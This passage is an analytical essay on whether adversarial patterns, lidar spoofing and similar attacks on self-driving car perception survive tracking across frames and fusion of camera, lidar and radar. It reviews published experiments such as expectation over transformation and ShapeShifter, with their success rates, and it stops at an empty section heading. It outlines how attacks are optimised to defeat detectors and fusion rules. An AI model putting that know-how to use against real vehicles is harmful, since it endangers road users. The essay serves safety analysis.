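# Whether adversarial examples survive multi-frame and multi-sensor fusion in autonomous driving, and what that implies for safety

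## How a self-driving car combines frames and sensors, and where an attack can enter

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The alteration often looks insignificant to a person, such as a faint change in the pixels of a photograph or a patch of coloured print on the back of a van. Researchers usually find adversarial examples by starting from an ordinary input, measuring how the model's output shifts as they change it, and keeping the changes that push the output towards the error they want. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and so are the models that self-driving cars use to find vehicles, pedestrians and signs.

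How much danger this poses on the road is harder to judge, because a self-driving car acts on more than one image. Its cameras deliver tens of images a second, and its software links their contents over time. Many robotaxis also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Fooling a model on one image therefore does not necessarily make a car brake or crash. Some researchers think this makes such attacks impractical, while others think it only makes them harder or changes what they do to the car.

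### Patterns, objects and false signals

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, separates digital attacks, which change pixel values directly, from physical attacks, which change the world in front of the sensor. Physical attacks matter more on the road, because an attacker who can rewrite the camera feed already has access to the car's computer and has simpler ways to do harm. Many published results still come from digital attacks, because researchers can test them on recorded video without a car.

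A physical adversarial example is a real object, printed pattern or projected light that causes the error when a sensor records it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early printed example, a set of stickers on a stop sign that fooled a popular object-detection model, though only indoors and at short range. Distance, viewing angle and lighting all change what the camera records, so a pattern has to keep working as they vary. A printed pattern also affects almost only the camera, because ink doesn't change the shape of a flat sheet of paper and a lidar measures nearly the same surface with or without it.

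An attacker can also design an object's shape so that it returns an odd set of lidar points and looks odd in the camera image. One object can therefore disturb both sensors, and possibly radar too, since radar echoes also depend on shape.

Spoofing sends false signals into a sensor and requires no physical object. For example, an attacker can send laser pulses that a lidar records as points on an object. A lidar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return (about a third of a microsecond from 50 m away), so a false pulse that arrives at the right moment becomes a point in empty space. Spoofing corrupts the measurement itself, and the model downstream may interpret the false data correctly, whereas a printed pattern makes the model misinterpret an accurate measurement. Li and colleagues also list jamming, which only stops the sensor from returning useful data.

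Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses knowledge of the target model's internals to calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. A black-box attack works without that knowledge, for instance by sending the model many inputs and watching the outputs, or by building the attack on a similar model in the hope that it also works on the target. Of the 29 adversarial attacks on machine vision that Li and colleagues tabulate, 20 are white-box. The software in a commercial robotaxi is not public, so published success rates may not apply to it.

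### One stopped car, from sensor to brake

Suppose that a self-driving car is travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) and another car has stopped in its lane, 50 m ahead.

**Sensing.** The camera records a flat image of the stopped car, including its colour, outline and lit brake lights. It does not measure distance, so the software has to infer that from the car's apparent size, its position on the road surface or several views at once. The lidar returns a cluster of points on the rear of the car, each with a measured position in three dimensions. These points give the car's shape and distance, but lidar does not capture the text on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and speed from the echo. *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes radar as robust in fog and rain but lower in resolution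 than cameras and lidar, so it separates neighbouring objects less finely. Speed does not help radar distinguish a stopped car from the guardrail and signpost beside it, because all three are stationary.

**Detection.** The detector is the model that finds and labels objects in one frame of sensor data. It turns a camera image into a list of boxes, each with a label (such as "car") and a confidence score, and a lidar point cloud into three-dimensional boxes. Most published adversarial examples target this stage. Even without an attacker, the detector misses a real car in some frames and reports a nonexistent one in others, and much of the later processing exists to correct these errors.

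**Association.** The tracker links detections of the same object across frames into a track, with a position and velocity. The stopped car already has a track from earlier frames, and the software must determine which of the new boxes belongs to it. A common measure of fit is "intersection over union", the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two equal boxes offset sideways by a quarter of their width score 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. A matching algorithm then pairs boxes with tracks to maximize the total fit, and rejects pairs that fit too poorly.

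**Predict and update.** Each track has a Kalman filter, a procedure for estimating something that moves from measurements that are noisy. It alternates between two steps. In the predict step it moves the object along at its last estimated velocity. With position $p$, velocity $v$ and a time $\Delta t$ between frames:

$$p^- = p + v\,\Delta t, \qquad v^- = v$$

In the update step it compares the prediction with the newly measured position $z$ and corrects both numbers by a share of the difference:

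$$p = p^- + K_p\,(z - p^-), \qquad v = v^- + K_v\,(z - p^-)$$

The gains $K_p$ and $K_v$ set the size of the correction. For position, the gain is $K_p = P/(P + \text{cov})$, where $P$ is the uncertainty in the filter's prediction and cov is the noise that engineers expect in a measurement. The lower they set cov, the more closely the estimate follows the detector and the less it depends on the track's past.

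Some illustrative numbers help. At 30 frames a second the gap to the stopped car should shrink by 0.52 m per frame, so the filter predicts 49.48 m. Suppose that the detector instead puts the car at 49.78 m, an error of 0.3 m. With $K_p = 0.5$ the new estimate is 49.63 m, which is harmless. The velocity is the more delicate part. A jump of 0.3 m in a thirtieth of a second would, at face value, mean a change of 9 m/s. With $K_v = 3$ per second the filter accepts only a tenth of that, and its estimate of the closing speed falls from 15.6 to 14.7 m/s. But the next prediction starts from the altered velocity, so a position error in one frame outlives that frame. (The published attacks on tracking start from this property.)

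When the detector misses the car altogether, the filter keeps predicting without a measurement to update it, which is called coasting. The track's uncertainty $P$ grows with every missed frame, so the next detection gets more weight.

**Acceptance and deletion.** The tracker uses two thresholds to decide when to accept and delete tracks. The hit count, H, is the number of consecutive frames in which the detector must find an object before the tracker accepts it, which prevents a false detection in a single frame from creating a track. The reserved age, R, is the number of consecutive frames for which the detector may miss a tracked object before the tracker deletes it, so that the tracker doesn't lose a real car when the detector briefly misses it. Jia and colleagues follow an earlier recommendation to set H to 0.2 × the frame rate and R to 2 × the frame rate, which gives 6 and 60 frames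 at 30 frames a second.

Those settings correspond to 0.2 and 2 seconds, in which a self-driving car at 35 mph travels about 3 m and 31 m. The drawback of a large R is that a track that no longer matches anything real can remain in the car's path for two seconds. Jia and colleagues note that deployed systems usually use smaller values for both, and they also test R = 5 with H = 2. An experiment's settings matter because preventing detection for 60 frames in a row is a very different task from preventing it for five.

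**Prediction, planning and braking.** The accepted tracks go to a module that forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds. For the stopped car the forecast is that it stays put. The planner chooses a path and a speed that avoid every forecast position, and the controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The distance that the car then needs to stop is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

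where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the deceleration. At 35 mph, with 6 m/s² as a round figure for hard braking, $d$ comes to about 20 m, and the stop takes 2.6 seconds. Any delay before the brakes bite adds to this; six frames of waiting for a new track add 3 m. Because the speed enters as a square, 70 mph needs about 80 m.

Comparing an attack's range with the braking distance shows whether the self-driving car can still stop in time. If a pattern hides a stopped car at 50 m but permanently stops working at 40 m, the self-driving car still has twice the distance it needs to brake. If the pattern keeps the stopped car hidden from 50 m down to 15 m, braking alone cannot prevent a collision.

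Khan and colleagues describe each module in this chain as relying on the correctness of the previous module's output, so an error in perception can cascade into planning and control. Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that perception errors "propagate and amplify". This is a fair description of the interfaces, but it understates the role of the tracker, which discounts the detector's output until it is consistent across several frames. Some errors grow along the chain, but others die out, and a perception error that survives need not change how the car drives.

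Some cars also don't separate these stages so clearly. Jia and colleagues built their tracker to resemble the open-source driving systems of the time, including Baidu's Apollo. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model Y owner's manual, describes a computer that takes in camera data, runs neural networks on it and makes driving decisions. A large neural network can carry information from frame to frame without any explicit H or R. It may well be just as hard to fool with an attack that lasts only a frame or two, but nobody can look up in a settings file how many frames an attack would need.

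### Three places to combine sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the scene. Engineers can fuse the data before detection, inside the detection network, or after detection, and the choice determines what a false reading from one sensor can corrupt.

Early fusion joins the data before detection. For the stopped car, the software projects each lidar point onto the camera image, which gives the pixels on the car's rear window a measured distance. One detector then works on the combined data. The projection depends on knowing exactly how the two sensors are positioned relative to each other. If that calibration is off, the software assigns distances to the wrong pixels.

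In feature-level fusion, each sensor's data passes through the first part of a network separately. In a typical design, the camera branch and the lidar branch each produce a grid of numbers covering the road as seen from above. The network stacks the two grids cell by cell, and a shared final stage finds the stopped car in the stack. Training, not the engineers, determines how much weight the camera gets relative to the lidar, and that weight can differ from scene to scene. Feature-level fusion is not sharply distinct from early fusion. Khan and colleagues recognise only early and late fusion, and their formula for early fusion joins features that each sensor's branch has already extracted.

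Late fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor and merges the results. The lidar detector outputs a 3D box, which the software projects into the camera image. If the projected box overlaps the camera's box by more than some threshold, the two count as one car. This design is the easiest to inspect, and it requires engineers to write a rule for when the sensors disagree, such as when the lidar detects a car and the camera does not. If one sensor's detection is enough, an attacker must defeat both sensors to hide a car but only needs to fool one to invent a car. If both sensors must agree, the attacker can hide a car by defeating one sensor but must fool both to invent one. No simple rule like these makes both attacks hard, although a weighted rule can reduce the tradeoff.

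Late fusion can also happen in the Kalman filter. The filter's update step can take a camera detection in one cycle and a radar echo in the next, each with its own noise setting, so that radar mostly corrects the velocity and the camera mostly corrects the sideways position.

Lidar and radar mostly add independent evidence about whether something solid is there, where it is and how fast it moves. The car gets a traffic light's colour and a speed limit's digits only from its cameras, so lidar and radar don't protect those readings from attack, though a map or several camera views may add some protection.

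How much of this applies depends on the fleet. Waymo and Zoox are the two main American robotaxi services that use cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo is much larger. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that it provides about 500,000 trips a week in 11 cities and has driven more than 220 million miles, compared with 3 million for Zoox. Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026) describes the three sensor types on Zoox's purpose-built vehicle. Waymo (2026) says its current, sixth-generation system uses cameras, lidar and imaging radar, with microphones for sirens. When Waymo (2024) unveiled the system, it had 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The company says lidar and radar provide the necessary redundancy when a camera's view is limited, but that claim is about rain, grime and ice, and may not hold against someone trying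 to deceive the system.

Tesla (2025), by contrast, called its approach "a camera-only architecture with neural networks", and its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) still refers to "vision-based technologies". According to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), its Robotaxi service operates in seven metropolitan areas, with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area and unsupervised rides expanding in the other six. The update also lists 1.48 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance product in customers' cars, which needs an attentive driver at all times. This product builds its model of the surroundings from cameras at the front, rear, left and right, according to its manual.

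The argument about combining frames therefore applies to all of these vehicles, but the one about combining different kinds of sensor does not apply to Tesla's. Several cameras with overlapping views help when there is dirt on one lens, but they help less against a printed pattern on the car ahead, because every camera that has the pattern in view records the same print from a slightly different angle.

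### What an attacker wants, and how researchers count success

A hiding attack makes the car miss an object that is there. Applied to the stopped car, it threatens a collision. A creation attack makes the car perceive an object that is not there, which would probably cause a false emergency stop. A displacement attack makes the car perceive a real object in the wrong place or with the wrong velocity, and the result depends on the direction of the error. Jia and colleagues give two examples. If the track of a parked car shifts from the kerb into the lane, the self-driving car may brake unnecessarily, and a driver behind may run into it. If the track of the car in front shifts out of the lane, the planner treats the road as empty and may not slow down. A displacement attack can therefore have the same result as a hiding or creation attack without changing the number of objects the car perceives.

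Researchers measure the success of these attacks in two main ways, and much of the disagreement about the attacks comes from confusing the two. The component-level success rate is the share of frames or scenes in which an attack makes the perception model err, and measuring it requires a model and a set of images. The system-level success rate is the share of drives in which the attack makes the car break a traffic rule, stop needlessly or collide. Measuring it requires a whole driving system and a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what its sensors record next. For example, if the car brakes as it approaches a stopped car, the stopped car grows more slowly in the image and the viewing angle shifts later, which changes the number of frames the attack can affect.

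Some measures test the tracker but not how the car drives. Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful if, after it stops, the tracker can no longer match the real object to any existing track. This test is stricter than fooling the detector because it also depends on H, R and the Kalman filter. But they ran it on 20 recorded video clips, where the tracker's output cannot change how the camera car drives, so they could not measure how often a car would have braked or crashed.

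The share of frames in which an attack fools the detector does not determine its effect on the track. A pattern that fools the detector in nine frames out of ten can leave the track of a stopped car intact, because each detection in the tenth frame resets the count of missed frames before it reaches R, the number at which the tracker deletes the track. An attack that affects only a few frames can still do damage if the tracker sets the object's velocity in those frames.

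## The case that many frames and many sensors make attacks impractical

The argument from many frames goes back to July 2017, when Lu, Sibai and colleagues published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They objected that earlier tests of printed adversarial examples had ignored how a car's camera records a road sign from changing distances and angles as the car approaches. Because the camera's resolution is fixed, a distant sign covers few pixels and the fine detail of a printed pattern blurs. They argued that a pattern might fool the model at one distance, but the camera records the sign at many distances.

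### Stop signs on paper and on the road

To test this, Lu and colleagues photographed real stop signs from a car and calculated altered versions of 100 of them, intended to make YOLO, a widely used detector, detect nothing. They used three white-box methods. The "fast sign" method (sign as in plus or minus) changes every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that raises the model's error. The iterative method takes 20 smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time. L-BFGS, named after a standard optimization algorithm, searches for a small change that produces the error. They allowed much larger changes than researchers usually did, so that a failure couldn't be attributed to changes that were too small.

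They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. An A4 sheet is much smaller than a stop sign, so these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. An example "stopped being adversarial" if YOLO detected the sign in the new photograph.

| Method | Distance | Unaltered signs YOLO found | Altered signs YOLO found | Examples that stopped being adversarial |
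|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sign | 0.5 m | 65% | 57% | 78% |
| Fast sign | 1.5 m | 28% | 29% | 82% |
| Iterative | 0.5 m | 65% | 29% | 32% |
| Iterative | 1.5 m | 28% | 27% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 0.5 m | 65% | 34% | 51% |
| L-BFGS | 1.5 m | 28% | 33% | 93% |

The iterative attack gives the clearest support for their argument. At 0.5 m most of its examples still worked, but at 1.5 m 86% had stopped working. (The percentages match 21 of 65 signs and 24 of 28, so they apparently count only the signs that YOLO could find without any alteration.)

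The other columns show, however, that YOLO detected about the same share of the iteratively altered signs at both distances, 29% and 27%. Its detection rate for ordinary signs fell so low at 1.5 m that the attack could hardly reduce it further. The result suggests that the pattern loses its effect with distance, but it doesn't show that a car would reliably detect the altered sign, because at 1.5 m this detector missed about seven signs in ten with or without an attack.

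Greater distance also doesn't always help the defender. Lu and colleagues made other patterns against a separate sign classifier, and these were coarser and easier to make out from further away. For the fast sign version, the share that stopped working fell from 70% at 0.5 m to 22% at 1.5 m. The 22% figure seems to rest on only nine signs, but Lu and colleagues accept that each pattern has a distance at which it works best, which need not be the closest.

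For the road test, the researchers attached poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times while a windscreen camera sent the detector two frames a second. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it called a sign a sports ball in two frames and labelled it correctly in all the others, and the researchers attributed even these errors to low resolution and ordinary detector error. But at two frames a second, a car travelling at 35 mph covers 7.8 m between images, so the test could have missed a pattern that worked only over a few metres of the approach.

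Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had made stronger adversarial signs by covering stop signs with posters and stickers. These fooled a classifier, a model that labels an image without searching it for objects. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Evtimov's videos for *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

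Their explanation was that Evtimov's test had cropped each image closely around the sign and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and the sign's position within that box shifts from frame to frame. The pattern has to survive these shifts as well as changes in scale, viewing angle and light.

Lu and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for doubt. If a model is accurate on ordinary images, the regions of images where it errs must be small, perhaps thin tubes running between the correct ones. As a camera moves around a sign, varying its distance and two viewing angles, the images it records form a continuous three-dimensional sheet. For the sign to stay adversarial throughout, the whole sheet would have to lie inside the regions of error, and it isn't obvious why a network's errors should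 line up with a camera's movements. Lu and colleagues suggested one possible reason, which they considered unproven. Networks are trained on many views of each object, and their errors might inherit the same structure. They claimed only that nobody had yet built a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

### A majority vote over frames

If a pattern works only from some distances, the car needs a way to discount the frames in which it works. Lu and colleagues thought a "simple rolling majority voting algorithm" would be enough. The software classifies the sign in each frame and uses the majority result from the last several frames. They expected attacks to be weakest when the sign first comes into range, so the early classifications would be correct and a few later errors would not change the majority.

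How much a vote helps depends on how often the attack wins a single frame. Suppose that the software votes over nine frames, and that the attack fools the detector in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if the attack wins at least five frames:

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

With $p = 0.3$ this comes to about 10%, a third of the single-frame error. With $p = 0.7$ it comes to about 90%, and the car would do better to trust one frame at random. Voting reduces the error only when $p$ is below 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 it changes nothing. With 25 frames, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time at $p = 0.3$ and more than 98% of the time at $p = 0.7$.

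The calculation also assumes that the frames are independent. If they all succeed or fail together, nine frames carry no more information than one, and the error at $p = 0.3$ stays at 30%. Real frames fall somewhere in between, depending heavily on their spacing. At 35 mph and 30 frames a second, nine consecutive frames span about 4 m of road, and a sign 50 m away looks almost the same in all of them. At two frames a second they span more than 60 m, so the views differ much more. But the vote takes four seconds, and the car needs 20 m to stop once it starts braking hard.

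Lu and colleagues themselves provide some evidence against independence. They found that detector errors are "quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent", so they took several pictures in the same setting to tell the two apart. A vote across frames removes random errors well but is much less effective against consistent ones, unless the view changes enough between frames to break the pattern.

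A tracker can be much harder to beat than a simple majority vote. Jia and colleagues estimated that an attack on the detector alone must succeed in over 98% of frames to defeat a tracker. Waymo's software can also remember objects that its sensors can't currently detect. For example, it can remember a car that has disappeared behind a slow truck on a freeway before it attempts to merge (Waymo, 2021). An attack that begins after such a system has registered an object must therefore do more than remove it from the next frame. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), which proposes a defence that compares detections between video frames, reports that tracking makes attacks harder but that carefully made examples can still succeed.

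### Sensors that fail for different reasons

Combining more frames from one camera doesn't remove the weaknesses those frames share. Lidar and radar don't have the same weaknesses, so to hide a stopped car from all three sensors, an attacker has to change how it looks, disturb its laser echoes and mask its radio echoes at the same time. If each attack works 30% of the time, independently of the others, all three work together 2.7% of the time. This assumes that the self-driving car brakes when any one sensor detects an obstacle, a rule that also makes it easier to cause the car to stop needlessly.

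In Waymo's cars, lidar can help the software work out that a stop sign detected by the camera is really a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus. The image does contain a stop sign, but the lidar returns from a flat window or the back of a bus don't have the shape of a sign on a pole. The same check should defeat many creation attacks that use a picture of an object, such as a pedestrian on a poster.

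The number of sensors that an attacker faces can depend on distance. Waymo describes a truck with its fifth-generation system approaching slowing traffic on a freeway. Cameras and radar detect the traffic first, and the truck starts to slow down based on their data. Detailed lidar data refines the response later. In a 2024 announcement, Waymo said its sixth-generation system has overlapping fields of view up to 500 m away, and called redundancies "essential" as backups for reliability and unexpected weather.

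Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, thinks this kind of design doesn't go far enough. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that sensors feeding one shared model of the surroundings are complementary, not redundant, because the car depends on all of them together. Mobileye splits the sensors into two channels, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar. Each channel has to detect everything relevant to driving and build its own complete model, and Mobileye applies its rules for safe driving to each model separately. To check that each channel could work alone, Mobileye ran one test fleet on cameras only and another on radar and lidar only. Amnon Shashua, its chief executive, compares the design to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same time.

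According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, this separation allows each channel to be validated with tens of thousands of hours of driving data, whereas a system that fuses its sensors early would need hundreds of millions. Suppose each channel makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. If the errors are independent, the rates multiply, so both channels err in the same hour once in 100 million hours. The company then only has to demonstrate the 10,000-hour figure for each channel.

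Mobileye's design probably comes closer than any other in the industry to what this argument requires, because the camera channel and the other channel share no network through which an attack on the camera could spread. However, Mobileye, like Waymo, defends its design as protection against accidental failures, not deliberate attacks.

For road signs, the extra source of information is usually a map. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, who worked on security at Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, spoke at the Black Hat security conference in 2018. According to The Register's *Say what you will about self-driving cars* (2018), Miller said that the cars carried detailed maps with the position of every tree, kerb and stop sign. A sticker that hides a stop sign from the camera therefore doesn't remove it from the map. Miller and Valasek also dismissed GPS spoofing as a way to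 misdirect a car, because the cars located themselves by matching lidar readings to the map and barely used GPS.

Mobileye made a similar reply in 2020, after researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign. The Register (2020) reports that the camera in a Tesla Model X read the sign as 85 mph in 25 of 43 tests, and that the trick didn't always work while the car was moving. When the camera misread the sign, the cruise control set the wrong target speed every time. In MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, a Mobileye spokesperson says that the camera wasn't designed for autonomous driving, and that self-driving cars would also have crowdsourced maps and other redundancy. This is a reasonable answer for a permanent speed limit, but a map helps less with a temporary sign at roadworks and doesn't help with a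 car that stopped in the lane a minute ago.

### Aim, timing and easier sabotage

An attack that would work in theory still has to reach a moving car. Someone firing laser pulses, for example, has to hit a small sensor on a vehicle that may be travelling at 15 m/s, and a timing error of 6.7 nanoseconds moves a false lidar point by a metre. Slides from a 2019 keynote at TROOPERS, a security conference, call timing "critical" for placing false lidar points. They also describe camera attacks up to then as mostly white-box and unreliable when the viewing conditions changed. An attacker who wants to fool all the sensors has to solve these problems at the same time, for as long as it takes to fool the tracker.

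Attackers also have difficulty practising. In a 2019 talk summarized in McLellan's *Charlie Miller* (2019), Miller pointed out that nobody could buy a robotaxi. The operators owned all the cars, tracked them and brought them back to a garage each night. Miller worried most about remote attacks that could take physical control of a whole fleet from anywhere, and much less about physical attacks, such as plugging a device into a car's diagnostic port, because they "don't scale".

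I think that last point applies only loosely to adversarial patterns, though people sometimes extend it to them. One altered sign affects every vulnerable car that passes it, and anyone with the file can print another copy. Still, a roadside pattern gives its maker far less power than control of a fleet would.

It is unclear why an attacker would bother making an adversarial stop sign. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that a subtle one takes effort and expertise and may not work on the car's actual software. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down takes neither, and it works from every angle, at every distance and in any light. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Self-driving cars therefore have to stay safe when the detector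 gets a stop sign wrong, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

This argument is strong for stop signs but weaker for some other targets. Passers-by will notice a bag over a sign and may report it, while a few odd stickers could stay up for weeks. The paper acknowledges that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny. An attacker also has no equally simple way to make a stopped car disappear from a lane in daylight. But there are many crude ways to cause needless braking, such as throwing a cardboard box into the road.

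### What the view assumes

This view assumes that errors vary between frames and are independent between sensors, and that the attacker does not design the attack to work against multiple frames and sensors together.

The evidence that variation between frames disrupts attacks is real but narrow. In the July 2017 experiments, Lu and colleagues calculated each pattern from a single image, without optimizing it to work at different distances. The patterns' failure at other distances shows that patterns made this way are fragile.

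The assumption that sensors fail independently is hard to satisfy even without an attacker. In the Mobileye example, two channels that each err once in 10,000 hours err together once in 100 million hours if their errors are independent. If only 1% of the camera channel's errors have a cause that also defeats radar and lidar, the two channels would err together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. Shashua's example of two phones that are unlikely to crash together covers only accidental failures, whereas an attacker would look for a cause that makes both fail.

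Researchers challenged the assumption about the attacker's design almost at once. Lu and colleagues ended their July paper by asking whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact". Within days, OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) presented images optimized to fool classifiers across a range of scales and angles. By December, three of the four Illinois researchers had changed their answer. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN across video sequences, although the patterns needed large changes to the sign.

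## The case that an attacker can design for the whole system

Lu and colleagues calculated their July 2017 patterns from single images. The patterns that fooled detectors in December were calculated from many video frames at once, and the opposing view builds on that change. An attacker who knows that a car combines many frames can look for a pattern that works in most of them. If the car also checks its camera against a lidar, the attacker can look for an object that fools both, and researchers have since designed such objects. On this view, multiple frames, sensors and fusion rules make the attacker's calculation harder, but the attacker can still account for them.

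### Expectation over transformation

An ordinary adversarial example is fragile. In July 2017, OpenAI showed a picture of a cat that a classifier labelled as a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the correct label.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, describe a general way to remove this fragility, called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of transformations. Each transformation $t$ turns the altered object $x'$ into the image that a camera would record from some distance, at some angle and in some light. The attacker then looks for the $x'$ that minimizes an average over all of these views:

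$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(t(x'))\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big]$$

The loss $L$ is low when the attack works. For an attack that hides a stop sign, $L$ can be the detector's confidence that the image contains one. The second term measures how different the altered object looks from the original $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives that difference.

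The computer can't average over infinitely many views, so it works in rounds. In each round, it draws a new batch of random views (40 for the three-dimensional objects in the paper) and calculates how small changes to the object would alter the loss in each one. It then averages the results and changes the object slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Changes that lower the loss at 10 m but raise it at 30 m tend to cancel out, while changes that lower it at most distances accumulate.

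The resulting attack keeps working as a car approaches because each new frame is roughly one more draw from $T$, provided that $T$ resembles the real road. A low average confidence also limits how often the attack can fail. If the detector's average confidence in the sign is $m$, and it reports a sign only above a threshold $\tau$, it can find the sign in at most a share $m/\tau$ of the views. With an average confidence of 5% and a threshold of 25%, that is at most a fifth. However, those views could all be in the last few metres, because the average doesn't determine where they fall.

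Athalye and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier. They altered 1,000 photographs and varied the size, rotation, position, brightness and noise of each in 1,000 random ways. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of the views. They also 3D-printed a turtle with altered colouring and photographed it 100 times from different positions. The classifier called it a rifle in 82 photographs, made some other error in 16 and recognized a turtle in two. It also classified an altered baseball as an espresso, as intended, in 59 of 100 photographs.

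Lu and colleagues had asked in July whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions. EOT showed that this is possible for classifiers. It also partly answers their theoretical doubt about why a network's errors would match the movements of a camera. They don't have to, because the optimization searches an enormous number of possible patterns and needs only one that the network gets wrong in nearly every view.

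Some defences randomly rescale or shift an image before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat these defences by averaging over the random changes too.

But including something in the calculation doesn't guarantee that a solution exists. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger alteration, and no pattern can survive a transformation that sets every pixel at random. In their simulations of 3D objects, the farthest camera position was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, whereas a car's distance from a sign falls by a factor of five as it approaches from 50 m to 10 m.

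### Signs that fooled detectors on video

Detectors were harder to fool than classifiers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Evtimov's group designed signs to work from varied distances and angles, but ordinary detectors still found them. Lu and colleagues, in their October reply, attributed this partly to the way the sign shifts within the detector's bounding box. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) reports a closely related problem, that the group's early patterns failed when the sign moved to a different part of the image. The October reply was right about the signs it tested, but both groups soon overcame the problem by designing for more varied views.

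For their December paper, Lu and colleagues filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They used 12 of the videos to design a pattern that minimized the highest stop-sign score Faster R-CNN gave any box in a frame, averaged over frames. When they edited three such patterns into the footage, Faster R-CNN found the sign in 12 of 260 frames, compared with all 260 when the sign was unaltered. They had used some of the 260 frames in the design.

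The attacks were much less successful when the patterns were printed. Two of the three patterns had little overall effect on a real sign. The third worked, mostly from further away, but it was so extreme that the sign hardly looked like a stop sign. Faster R-CNN detected that sign in 16% of the far frames, 16% of the middle-distance frames and 81% of the near ones, compared with 56%, 78% and 91% for an ordinary stop sign close to it. The ordinary sign was also smaller, so the comparison probably understates the pattern's effect.

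Eykholt and colleagues had more success with less extreme designs. They moved and rotated the sign at random in each round of the calculation, and reduced the highest stop-sign probability in any of the 1,805 boxes that YOLO v2 considers. They also favoured smooth patterns over pixelated ones, which increased the range. They tested a pair of rectangular stickers and a poster that covered the whole sign. The table shows the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign.

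| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (black-box) | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN (black-box) | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The videos began only 30 feet (9 m) from the sign, less than half the distance a car needs to stop from 35 mph, so these figures don't show whether the sign would be hidden when a car at that speed has to start braking. In the paper's creation attack, which the researchers call preliminary, stickers on a cupboard and an office wall made YOLO v2 report nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

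*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) is the strongest result of the period and covers a longer approach to the sign. Chen and colleagues applied EOT to Faster R-CNN, which proposes many overlapping boxes for one object and classifies each, so they averaged the loss over all the boxes as well as over the views. They changed only the red part of the sign and left the white lettering intact so people could still read it.

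The researchers put each printed sign beside a real one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 m) at 5 to 15 mph, filming 24 frames a second. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame, but it detected the three altered signs in only 1 of 405, 0 of 445 and 0 of 367 frames, respectively. This is strong evidence against the idea that changing distance reliably stops a pattern from fooling a detector, although the researchers knew the model and used conspicuous patterns. In indoor photographs, the stronger version of one sign succeeded at 93% of the positions, while a fainter version succeeded at only 13%.

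All of these success rates are for individual components. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports a later test in a full driving system, which found that attacks with misdetection rates above 70% can leave the car's behaviour unchanged.

### Why neighbouring frames fail together

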